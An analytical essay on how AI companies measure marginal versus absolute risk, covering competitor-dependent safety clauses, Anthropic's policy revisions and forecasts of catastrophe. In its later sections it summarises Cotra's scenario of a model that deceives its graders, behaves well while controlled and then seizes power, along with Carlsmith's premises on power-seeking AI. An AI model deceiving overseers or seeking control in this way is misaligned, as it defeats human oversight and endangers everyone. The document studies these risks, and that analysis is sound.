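Comparison also helps in assessing the risk of attacks, but it only gives the relative increase. If a new model raises each attempt's chance of success by a tenth, it raises the risk by a tenth however many people try. Working out how many more successful attacks to expect also requires an estimate of the baseline risk.

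### At least as safe as the old railway

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) lets a company justify a significant change to a railway system by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. If the company relies on comparison and the two systems differ, it must show that the new one is at least as safe.

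The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that France already had such a principle, called GAME ("globally at least equivalent"). A 2012 French decree requires every change to leave the whole national network at least as safe as before. Engineers now apply the idea to AI. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) proposes the human driver as the standard for a driverless train's cameras, and *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a closely related principle among the ways to judge automated cars.

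The railway precedent supports the method, but its conditions are much stricter than those AI developers have set themselves. Van Veen (2014) observes in *Is it safe enough?* that the regulation is based on the premise that the current situation is safe. He thought western Europe's railways met this condition because serious accidents there were very rare. The regulation also requires that the older system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. An AI developer, by contrast, can compare its model with one that no regulator ever approved.

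A railway company must also decide whether a change is significant enough to need the full assessment. To decide, it has to count recent small changes to the same system together and consider whether it could monitor and reverse the change. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor or reverse the release.

The railway rule allows no increase in risk. The baseline moves with every change, but the risk can't rise, however many changes are made, if each one leaves the network at least as safe as before. A moving baseline lets risk accumulate only when people also tolerate small increases.

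### The release of gpt-oss

When OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, it relied partly on a comparison with existing open models. It tested the larger model, including a version it had deliberately made as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), even this version fell short of "High" capability, a fixed threshold in the company's safety framework. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that the release would not, because on most of the evaluations at least one existing open model, as released, came close to matching the dangerous version.

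*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is a little more cautious, saying that gpt-oss may marginally increase biological capabilities but does not substantially advance the frontier. The dangerous version also did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the High threshold. The paper says these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

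OpenAI's comparison with other open models was fairly demanding, since it compared gpt-oss, retrained to be as dangerous as possible, with rivals' models in their ordinary state. Anyone able to retrain gpt-oss for harm could retrain those models too, so the true difference may have been smaller than the measured one. The result for o3 is less relevant to marginal risk because OpenAI kept o3's weights private and could still restrict access, so nobody had permanent access to the same abilities through o3.

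The fixed threshold was important to the decision because comparison alone would have allowed a much more dangerous gpt-oss if another company had already released a much more dangerous model.

### Scrutiny scaled to the frontier

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, jointly published guidance for releasing such models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing each model with existing tools and with proprietary models. They consider the added risk minimal if a model offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. They complain that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

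They would base the amount of checking on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation.

Tse and colleagues then sort releases into three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it restricts or stages the release, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, which security partners tested before the company widened access and then published the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. The classification must account for what other people could turn the model into. Tse and colleagues also count an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

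Under these rules, the amount of checking depends on how fast other companies move. A model that needs an outside audit this year might need only a simplified evaluation in two years, even though its abilities would be the same. The red zone provides some protection, because Tse and colleagues define it by unacceptable outcomes instead of by distance from the frontier. They also warn that small increases can compound over successive releases, and want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

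### How small increases add up

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines, and whether anyone notices such a trend depends on which one is used. Unlike a pre-AI baseline, which stays fixed, a post-AI baseline rises with every release that adds to the risk.

Suppose that companies release models one after another, and that each release raises the existing risk by 5%. If the risk at the start is $R_0$, then after *n* releases it is

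$$R_n = R_0 \times 1.05^n$$

| Number of releases | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 108% |
| 20 | 5% | 165% |

If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the total increase is 63%, because each 5% is added to a larger amount. Yet each company can truthfully report an increase of only 5%. Williams and colleagues call this gradual, unnoticed rise a "boiling frog" effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing new models with existing ones could easily produce exponential growth in risk. It accepts that such comparisons can be useful for assessing a particular model, but calls basing open-weight release decisions on them a slippery slope.

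A moving baseline can remove a risk from a company's safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, considers these frameworks especially valuable for risks where a model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. If rivals' models count as existing tools, a new model that is as dangerous as theirs no longer meets that condition.

With a baseline fixed at the start, the tenth company would have to report the whole 63% rise, although its own model adds only about 7.8% of the original risk, or an eighth of the total rise. Without its release, the risk would still be 55% above the starting level. A rule against releases that take the total rise above 60% would stop the tenth company but none of the first nine, even though all ten raised the risk by the same proportion.

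An analyst who uses a fixed date as the baseline can also attribute unrelated changes to AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment. The analyst can avoid this by holding only the AI models at their 2023 level and leaving everything else as it is now. That still doesn't separate one company's contribution from another's, so the post-AI figure remains useful for judging a single release.

The railway regulation offers a way to combine the two by counting small changes together. If a cumulative rise of 20% required a full assessment, the fourth release in the example would trigger one. A railway company can keep such a count for its own system, but somebody would have to take on the job of keeping one across models from competing companies.

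Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Reducing it is especially hard with open weights, because nobody can withdraw the models that raised it. People would have to rely mainly on defences outside the models, such as checks by companies that make DNA to order.

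### Anthropic's world of 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, fixes a baseline in this way. One of its thresholds concerns new chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise".

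Without the footnote, "otherwise" could mean a world that includes rivals' latest models. If those models could already replace the specialist, a new model with the same ability would make no difference, so it would not cross the threshold. With the footnote, the new model crosses the threshold whatever rivals have released. Since the footnote holds only AI models at their 2023 level, any added risk from cheaper laboratory equipment isn't attributed to the new model.

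Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic uses a post-AI baseline. It uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean arguing that its own systems pose relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. When it assesses each threat, it uses "absolute risk" in a special sense, to mean the risk that remains after its own safeguards. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk from all developers' models. Using both comparisons is sensible, provided readers notice which one a statement relies on.

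Even with a fixed baseline, the company can still decide how large a difference counts. Anthropic revised its weapons threshold in May 2026, saying the new version better tracked the threat it was concerned about. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, The Next Web reported, Anthropic said its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold.

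Those models might well have crossed the threshold under the old wording. The Next Web described the thresholds as having "moved", and also noted that Anthropic had loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models that year. Anthropic can reasonably reply that almost any capable model helps a biologist to some extent, and that the ability to replace a rare specialist is a more definite thing to test for. But it raised the requirement less than three months before reporting that its models might have met the old one, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because it understood the threat better or because its models might cross the threshold.

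## Safety rules that depend on what competitors do

Anthropic's weapons threshold compares each model with the world as it was in 2023, so a rival's release can't change whether a model crosses it, but it can still affect what Anthropic does next. An AI company's safety framework is its published policy on catastrophic risks. It usually sets thresholds of dangerous capability and lists the safeguards the company will apply once a model crosses one. Several companies have added clauses that let them relax those safeguards if a competitor offers a similar model with weaker ones. They reason that their own safeguards prevent less harm when people can turn to the competitor's model instead.

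Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. Other industries rarely do this. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest precedent they offer is research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

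### What the clauses allow

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It applies when another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities that OpenAI classes as High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in the same area, but only if it

- rigorously confirms that this has happened,
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
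- acknowledges the change publicly,
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and
- shares information to support that claim.

The fourth condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum rises and falls with the rival's safeguards. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI scored 80 and a rival 40. The fourth condition would let OpenAI drop to 41, and to 21 if the rival later fell to 20. Only the condition about overall risk could stop OpenAI from dropping that far.

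Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that lets it lower its security levels for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon make vaguer comparisons with the tools people already have, and Microsoft includes open-weight models among those tools.

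Meta's framework, published in February 2025, makes the comparison part of its definition of danger. A model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model is critical, because the catastrophe could occur with the other. Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, a dangerous model keeps its High rating even if the company reduces its safeguards. Williams and her colleagues could not tell how Meta applies its test.

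Anthropic's clause was very narrow at first. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help in the defence. It would do so only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the clause to cover any developer that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that loosening its own restrictions would then add little risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate.

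### Three judgements about a rival

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that relies on such a clause has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. None of the frameworks explains how the company would establish these things.

Companies struggle to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards. To judge a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and test results it can't compare with its own. Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside, because rivals keep some of them secret and two companies may achieve the same protection with different techniques. Developers can reduce these difficulties by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and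 Anthropic have done.

If a company gets each of the three judgements right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 51% of the time. Its errors also tend to weaken its own protections, because commercial pressure encourages it to overestimate a rival's capabilities and underestimate the rival's safeguards.

The third judgement depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon, Williams and her colleagues give three conditions under which the total risk would stay the same:

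- Bad actors know about the rival's less protected model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using both models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A terrorist might use the best-known model rather than the least protected one. If the company behind that model then lowers its safeguards, the terrorist becomes more likely to succeed.

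The householder's reasoning hardly works for accidents, because the harm depends on how many people use poorly protected models. Suppose weak safeguards lead to 10 serious harms per million users and strong ones to 2, and two companies have 100 million users each. If one company has weak safeguards and the other strong ones, 1,200 people suffer serious harm. If the second company weakens its safeguards to match, 2,000 do. Roughly the same is true of systems that might escape human control. If one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping, a second can nearly double the probability that some model escapes, and Williams and her colleagues add that escaped systems might make each other more dangerous.

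The argument for matching a rival is strongest when the harm comes from misuse and attackers can easily get a well-known model that is equally capable. An open-weight model may meet that description. This is also close to the one comparison that European rules appear to allow. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which fills in the details of the AI Act, separates security measures, which protect a model from theft, from safety measures, which limit the harm it can do. Williams and her colleagues read the Code as letting a company consider open models when it sets its security measures. That is sensible, since a thief gains little by stealing weights if he can download others just as good. They found it less clear whether the company may do the same for safety measures. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the uncertainty probably comes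 from the text rather than their reading of it.

Even a company that made all three judgements perfectly could help to erode standards. The small increases described earlier could slowly add up. Standards could also fall suddenly in a race to the bottom, if a single careless developer gave all the others grounds to lower their safeguards at once and so let the least responsible company set the standard for the industry.

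Anthropic and OpenAI defend their clauses by arguing that a safeguard does little for the world if a rival doesn't guard against the same danger. Williams and colleagues grant that this is intuitively reasonable, and that a company may also fear falling behind competitors that spend less on safety. But they point out that a good safety record can attract customers and staff, and that weakening a safeguard can create legal trouble. A company that once recognised a risk and guarded against it can't easily claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

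### Anthropic reverses its starting point

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3.0, which no longer implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. Protecting model weights from theft by governments is now only an industry recommendation. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on several developers. It argues that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while the rest went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

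Anthropic's earlier policy already made its commitments conditional on what competitors did, but the clause was in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the new policy as changing the baseline for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

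With perfect information, the two rules would often lead to the same safeguards. They differ when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which is most of the time if the three judgements are as hard as they look. In that case, the old rule kept the safeguards high, while the new one leaves them at the lower level.

Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current in December (Anthropic, 2026). Three of its commitments depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

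| What Anthropic finds | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | To delay as needed until it at least matches their protection |
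| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for a close race in which one competitor is careless, but none of these commitments requires a delay in that situation. In cases the table leaves out, Anthropic promises only to strongly consider pausing. The second commitment also stops applying if a single relevant competitor falls short, so one careless developer can still keep the standard low for the rest.

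Williams and Freund, who had both worked on the critical brief of October 2025, first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more favourable after studying it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its commitment to pause and honour it, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and later use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

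They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and credible signal of danger. They think a report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk while defending the release would not provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

Their case for honesty is convincing about the pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so little else. As Williams and Freund suggest, the company could have committed to a minimum level of staff or spending on its safety goals, or required the board to approve any release above some level of capability. Neither would be much of a burden, whatever its competitors did.

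### When other companies' risks are "unavoidable"

The new policy also has rules for what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, an argument based on the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the company concludes that systems such as its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it relies partly on this argument in deciding to go ahead, it must publish additional material that compares its models and safeguards with its competitors', explains how the comparison affected its assessment, sets out the benefits of continuing, and reports what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

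The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report on their own. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of the board, must also approve the report. This is a useful check because the two officers can't then make the decision alone. But the board and the trust would still have to decide what "unavoidably" means.

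Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can by itself prevent the other from taking a risk, so each can treat the other's risk as unavoidable, even though together they could avoid both. Calling the risk "unavoidable" is accurate if the question is what one company should do while the others carry on. It would be misleading if a government relied on it to judge what is possible, because a government can regulate all the companies.

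### Two ratings and several meanings of "absolute"

In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says it will address two levels of risk for each threat. The "marginal" risk is what its systems add to the risks from other developers' systems. The "absolute" risk is the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. This definition of absolute risk differs from the usual one, which is the total risk from all developers as they are, and from the July policy's, which is the risk left after Anthropic's own safeguards.

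An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, two careless developers have a 5% chance each, and these risks are independent.

| What is measured | Result |
|---|---|
| The careful developer's own risk after its safeguards ("absolute" in the July policy) | 1.0% |
| What it adds to the other two ("marginal") | 0.9 points |
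| The risk if all three were as careful ("absolute" in the February report) | 3.0% |
| The total risk from the three as they are | 10.7% |

The February definition stops a developer from excusing itself by pointing to its rivals, because the developer has to ask what would happen if everybody behaved as it does. It also helps the developer notice practices that are safe only while they are rare. But the calculation replaces careless rivals with careful ones, so a low rating is weak evidence that the industry is safe. The rule about publishing more has the same ambiguity. If "systems such as ours" has the February meaning, the developer in the example would ask whether 3.0% is high, without counting its rivals' carelessness.

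In the February report's summary, Anthropic gave one overall rating for each threat. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage by its models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from new types of these weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed a cost-benefit test for society. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

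In August Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. It did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public ones, but it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

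In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the August report for covering both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given that other developers exist. He disagreed with its rating for misalignment risk, which he was inclined to call medium, and noted that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". The definitions matter more now that a high rating can require Anthropic to publish more about its reasoning. The company has some incentive to avoid a "high" rating, though less than under the old policy, when an unfavourable finding could have meant a pause.

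### The third developer adds the least

The forum post that dismissed marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems compares AI companies with laboratories that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Suppose a badly run laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If a second laboratory is just as careless, that doesn't make the first one's conduct acceptable. The second also adds almost as much risk as the first, raising the chance of a pandemic within a year from 11% to 21%.

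The earlier example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster, is different because the risks are so high. In its full form, the 80% is the chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system settles the outcome, since an aligned one would prevent later misaligned ones from arising. There is a 90% chance that it is misaligned. With *n* developers, the probability of catastrophe is therefore

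$$P_n = 0.9 \times (1 - 0.2^n)$$

| Developers | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

If the three shared the total equally, each would account for 29.8 points, about ten times what the third one adds. But the developers are identical, so each can count itself as the third and report adding only 2.9 points. Each developer looks less responsible by this measure as more take part, and a fifth could report adding only about 0.1 points.

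The example assumes that the developers succeed or fail independently, but they use similar technology and may well succeed or fail together. If they always did, one developer alone would produce the full 72% risk, and the second and third would add nothing. However, another developer may also add risk through competition, by making the rest hurry, and a calculation that holds their behaviour fixed leaves this out.

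Someone else replied to the post that people at Anthropic don't justify their work by saying that they add little risk, and that they think they make a good outcome more likely, which is the argument for staying at the frontier. The three-developer example can't test that claim, because all the developers in it are equally likely to build a misaligned system. But from 2024 to early 2026, Anthropic's policy did make the weaker argument that the extra risk attributable to the company would be small.

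Derek Parfit discussed harms of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been, so on the counterfactual comparative account neither harms him. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. To exclude bystanders, he counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If all three developers would have succeeded, the group is all three. The baseline is then a world in which none of them builds the system, and together they are responsible for the whole 89.3 points.

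Courts have faced the same choice in asbestos cases. A claimant must ordinarily show that he would not have been harmed without the defendant's conduct. A worker exposed to asbestos at five mines can't show this about any one of them. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could in principle be held liable on the same basis as the mines where courts would hold the mines liable despite this.

English courts relaxed the test for a slightly different reason. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, could not prove which employer's dust had caused it. The House of Lords held the employers liable anyway. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it limited each employer's liability to a share proportional to the risk that employer had created, but Parliament quickly restored full liability for mesothelioma. If these rules were applied loosely to the three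 developers, each would be responsible for 2.9 points under the ordinary test, 29.8 under the rule in *Barker*, and all 89.3 under the rule Parliament chose.

In the example, one developer stopping alone would still reduce the risk by only 2.9 points. The larger figure is a reason for the developers to stop together, or for a government to stop them all. Anthropic partly accepts this reasoning, since it promises to report its efforts to encourage regulation whenever it relies on marginal risk. Williams and Freund think its own argument requires it to do more. If the danger comes from a collective action problem that only strong regulation can solve, they say, Anthropic should be pushing harder for that regulation.

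## Forecasts of what happens by default

People who campaign for AI regulation usually start from a forecast of what will happen without it. They often say that catastrophe is likely "by default", meaning on the default trajectory, the course they expect events to take if nobody takes special action. But forecasters differ over what counts as special, and the phrase has at least three meanings:

- **No special effort.** Developers take ordinary precautions, and nobody does much about catastrophe in particular.
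- **Present efforts continue.** Safety research, company policies and laws carry on much as they are now.
- **All things considered.** The forecaster gives an overall probability, which allows for whatever people will do as the danger becomes clearer.

A forecast that assumes no special effort, or only present efforts, is conditional. It gives the probability of catastrophe if people behave in a certain way. An all-things-considered forecast averages that probability over the ways people might behave, weighting each by how likely it is.

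Public forecasts of AI risk tend to leave out what they assume people will do about it. AI researchers often sum up their view as p(doom), a single number that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. That definition doesn't mention any assumption about how people respond.

### Why 40% and 15.5% can be the same view

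Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if no one responds to the warnings. She also thinks there is a 70% chance of a response, and that a response would cut the risk to 5%. These numbers are invented. Her overall probability is

$$0.3 \times 40\% + 0.7 \times 5\% = 12\% + 3.5\% = 15.5\%$$

Two people who quote 40% and 15.5% may therefore agree completely, and two people who both quote 15.5% may disagree about whether a response is worth the effort. One of them might hold the view above, on which a response removes 35 percentage points of risk, while the other might think the risk is 15.5% whatever anyone does.

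The overall figure is a poor guide to whether to respond, because it already assumes that people probably will. If a government finds 15.5% tolerable and relaxes, the chance of a response might fall from 70% to 40%, which would raise the overall risk to 26%.

### Cotra's three assumptions

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put her condition in the title of her argument. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argues that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over if three assumptions hold:

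- AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before the models could defeat all of humanity.
- A single training method, which rewards a model when people approve of its work on many different tasks, is enough to produce AI that can advance science by itself.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

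In Cotra's story, the people who grade a model called Alex make mistakes, so Alex sometimes earns more reward by deceiving them. Alex understands how its training works, and it behaves well as long as people control it. Later, many copies of Alex do scientific research that people can no longer follow, and seizing control becomes Alex's best strategy. If the company catches an early attempt, it penalises Alex, which probably teaches Alex to be more patient. A more careful company might stop and change its methods, but her third assumption rules that out.

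Cotra thought the assumption about training was plausible. She adopted the other two as a starting point for discussing how to reduce the risk, not because she believed them. She had found that conversations about takeover kept turning to how people would respond to warning signs, so she deliberately set that subject aside. Her "more likely than not" therefore corresponds to the 40% in the example, not the 15.5%. But she didn't think a race was far-fetched. She expected that if anyone could build such systems, somebody would try, perhaps an authoritarian government, and that everyone else would feel pressure to get there first.

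Her colleague Holden Karnofsky set the same condition in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, where he calls disaster likely by default and adds in brackets that he means "in the absence of specific countermeasures". Repeating his conclusion without that condition turns it into a much stronger claim.

### Ord's one in ten

The philosopher Toby Ord took the opposite approach in *The Precipice* (2020), putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at one in ten. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies.

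In his estimate, Ord allowed for the likelihood that people will come to take the risk seriously. He wrote that assuming business as usual would have made his estimates substantially higher and overstated the chance of catastrophe. He put the total for all existential risks at one in six, the odds in Russian roulette, and suggested that humanity had been heading for a game with two bullets in the gun but would probably remove one in time. Taken literally, that makes the business-as-usual figure one in three.

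An all-things-considered estimate can change because the technology changes or because people's reaction to it does. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord described both kinds of change. He thought the shift from game-playing agents to language models had mixed effects, the race between the largest technology companies had made things worse, and the new interest from governments had made them better. He left his estimate for AI roughly unchanged.

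### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) reached his estimate by multiplying six probabilities. Each is conditional on the earlier premises, and all concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
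| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith multiplies his conditional probabilities to get about 5%. The result is still an overall forecast, because those probabilities already account for how people would react. He gives the fourth premise only 65%, partly because he expects "warning shots", smaller failures that would alert people before a very costly one. He gives the fifth only 40%, partly because the world might respond effectively after a trillion dollars of damage.

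His premises can also yield a forecast that assumes no such reaction. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fourth and fifth probabilities would then be 90% and 80%. The product rises from 5% to 14%, with no change in anyone's opinion of the technology. People also often assume that the technology arrives. Dropping the first premise's 65% from Carlsmith's original calculation gives about 8%. The same person could therefore honestly quote 5%, 8% or 14%, depending on what the forecast assumes.

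In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so it doesn't show whether he had become more worried about the technology or less hopeful about the response. He had warned from the start that the number was unstable, and it ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for every premise.

### What the surveys ask

The largest survey of AI researchers let respondents decide what conditions to assume. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals. One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Another version asked about the same outcome, but only where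 the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%.

Neither version told respondents what to assume about safety work or regulation. The natural reading is that they should allow for whatever safety work and regulation they expected, but someone who thinks of risk as what happens if nobody acts could reasonably have answered on that basis. The median for catastrophe from loss of control was also higher than the median for catastrophe from AI of any kind, although the first is one kind of the second and can't be more probable. Different people answered the two versions, so no one need have contradicted themselves, but a change of wording was evidently enough to double the typical answer, and an unstated condition could easily matter as much.

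### "Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown"

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The update defines this roughly as the point where an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

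This is a forecast of when a capability will arrive, not of a catastrophe, and it assumes that present efforts continue. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, so they are trying to change the conditions their forecast assumes. That is consistent, since a warning about the present course is supposed to change it, but it makes the forecast harder to score. If governments impose a pause in the spring of 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears that year, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong.

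What counts as "substantial" also matters. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model presumably doesn't count, since the group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

The safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar forecast that month. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano said that the world was on pace for very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. "On pace" describes the present course, not how likely he thinks a pause is.

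### Alignment by default

Optimists use the phrase too. The alignment researcher John Wentworth asks in *Alignment By Default* what happens if AI stays on its current trajectory, with more data, more computing power and researchers keeping whatever seems to work. He describes a way this could end well:

1. A network that learns to predict the world forms simple internal representations of useful concepts. Networks already do this for trees, and Wentworth gives a 70% chance that they will do it for human values.
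2. Further training on human feedback then makes the system use that representation, instead of learning to model the feedback itself. He gives this a 10–20% chance if the first step succeeds.

Together these come to between 7% and 14%, and Wentworth puts the whole path at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, so he doesn't expect alignment by default. His 10% estimate doesn't imply a 90% chance of catastrophe, because people might still align AI by a more deliberate method.

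Adrià Garriga-Alonso expects alignment to happen by default. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* he argues that "intent-alignment is basically happening", meaning roughly that AI systems are starting to try to do what people want. He finds today's models really nice and somewhat naive. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough.

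His evidence comes from alignment research on language models, so his default already includes the results of that research, while Cotra's includes only basic precautions. Stating these conditions removes some of the apparent conflict, but the two would still disagree about what a well-behaved model shows. In Cotra's story, Alex also behaves well while people are in control, so the good behavior of present models is evidence against the story only to the extent that those models could hide bad intentions and have a reason to.

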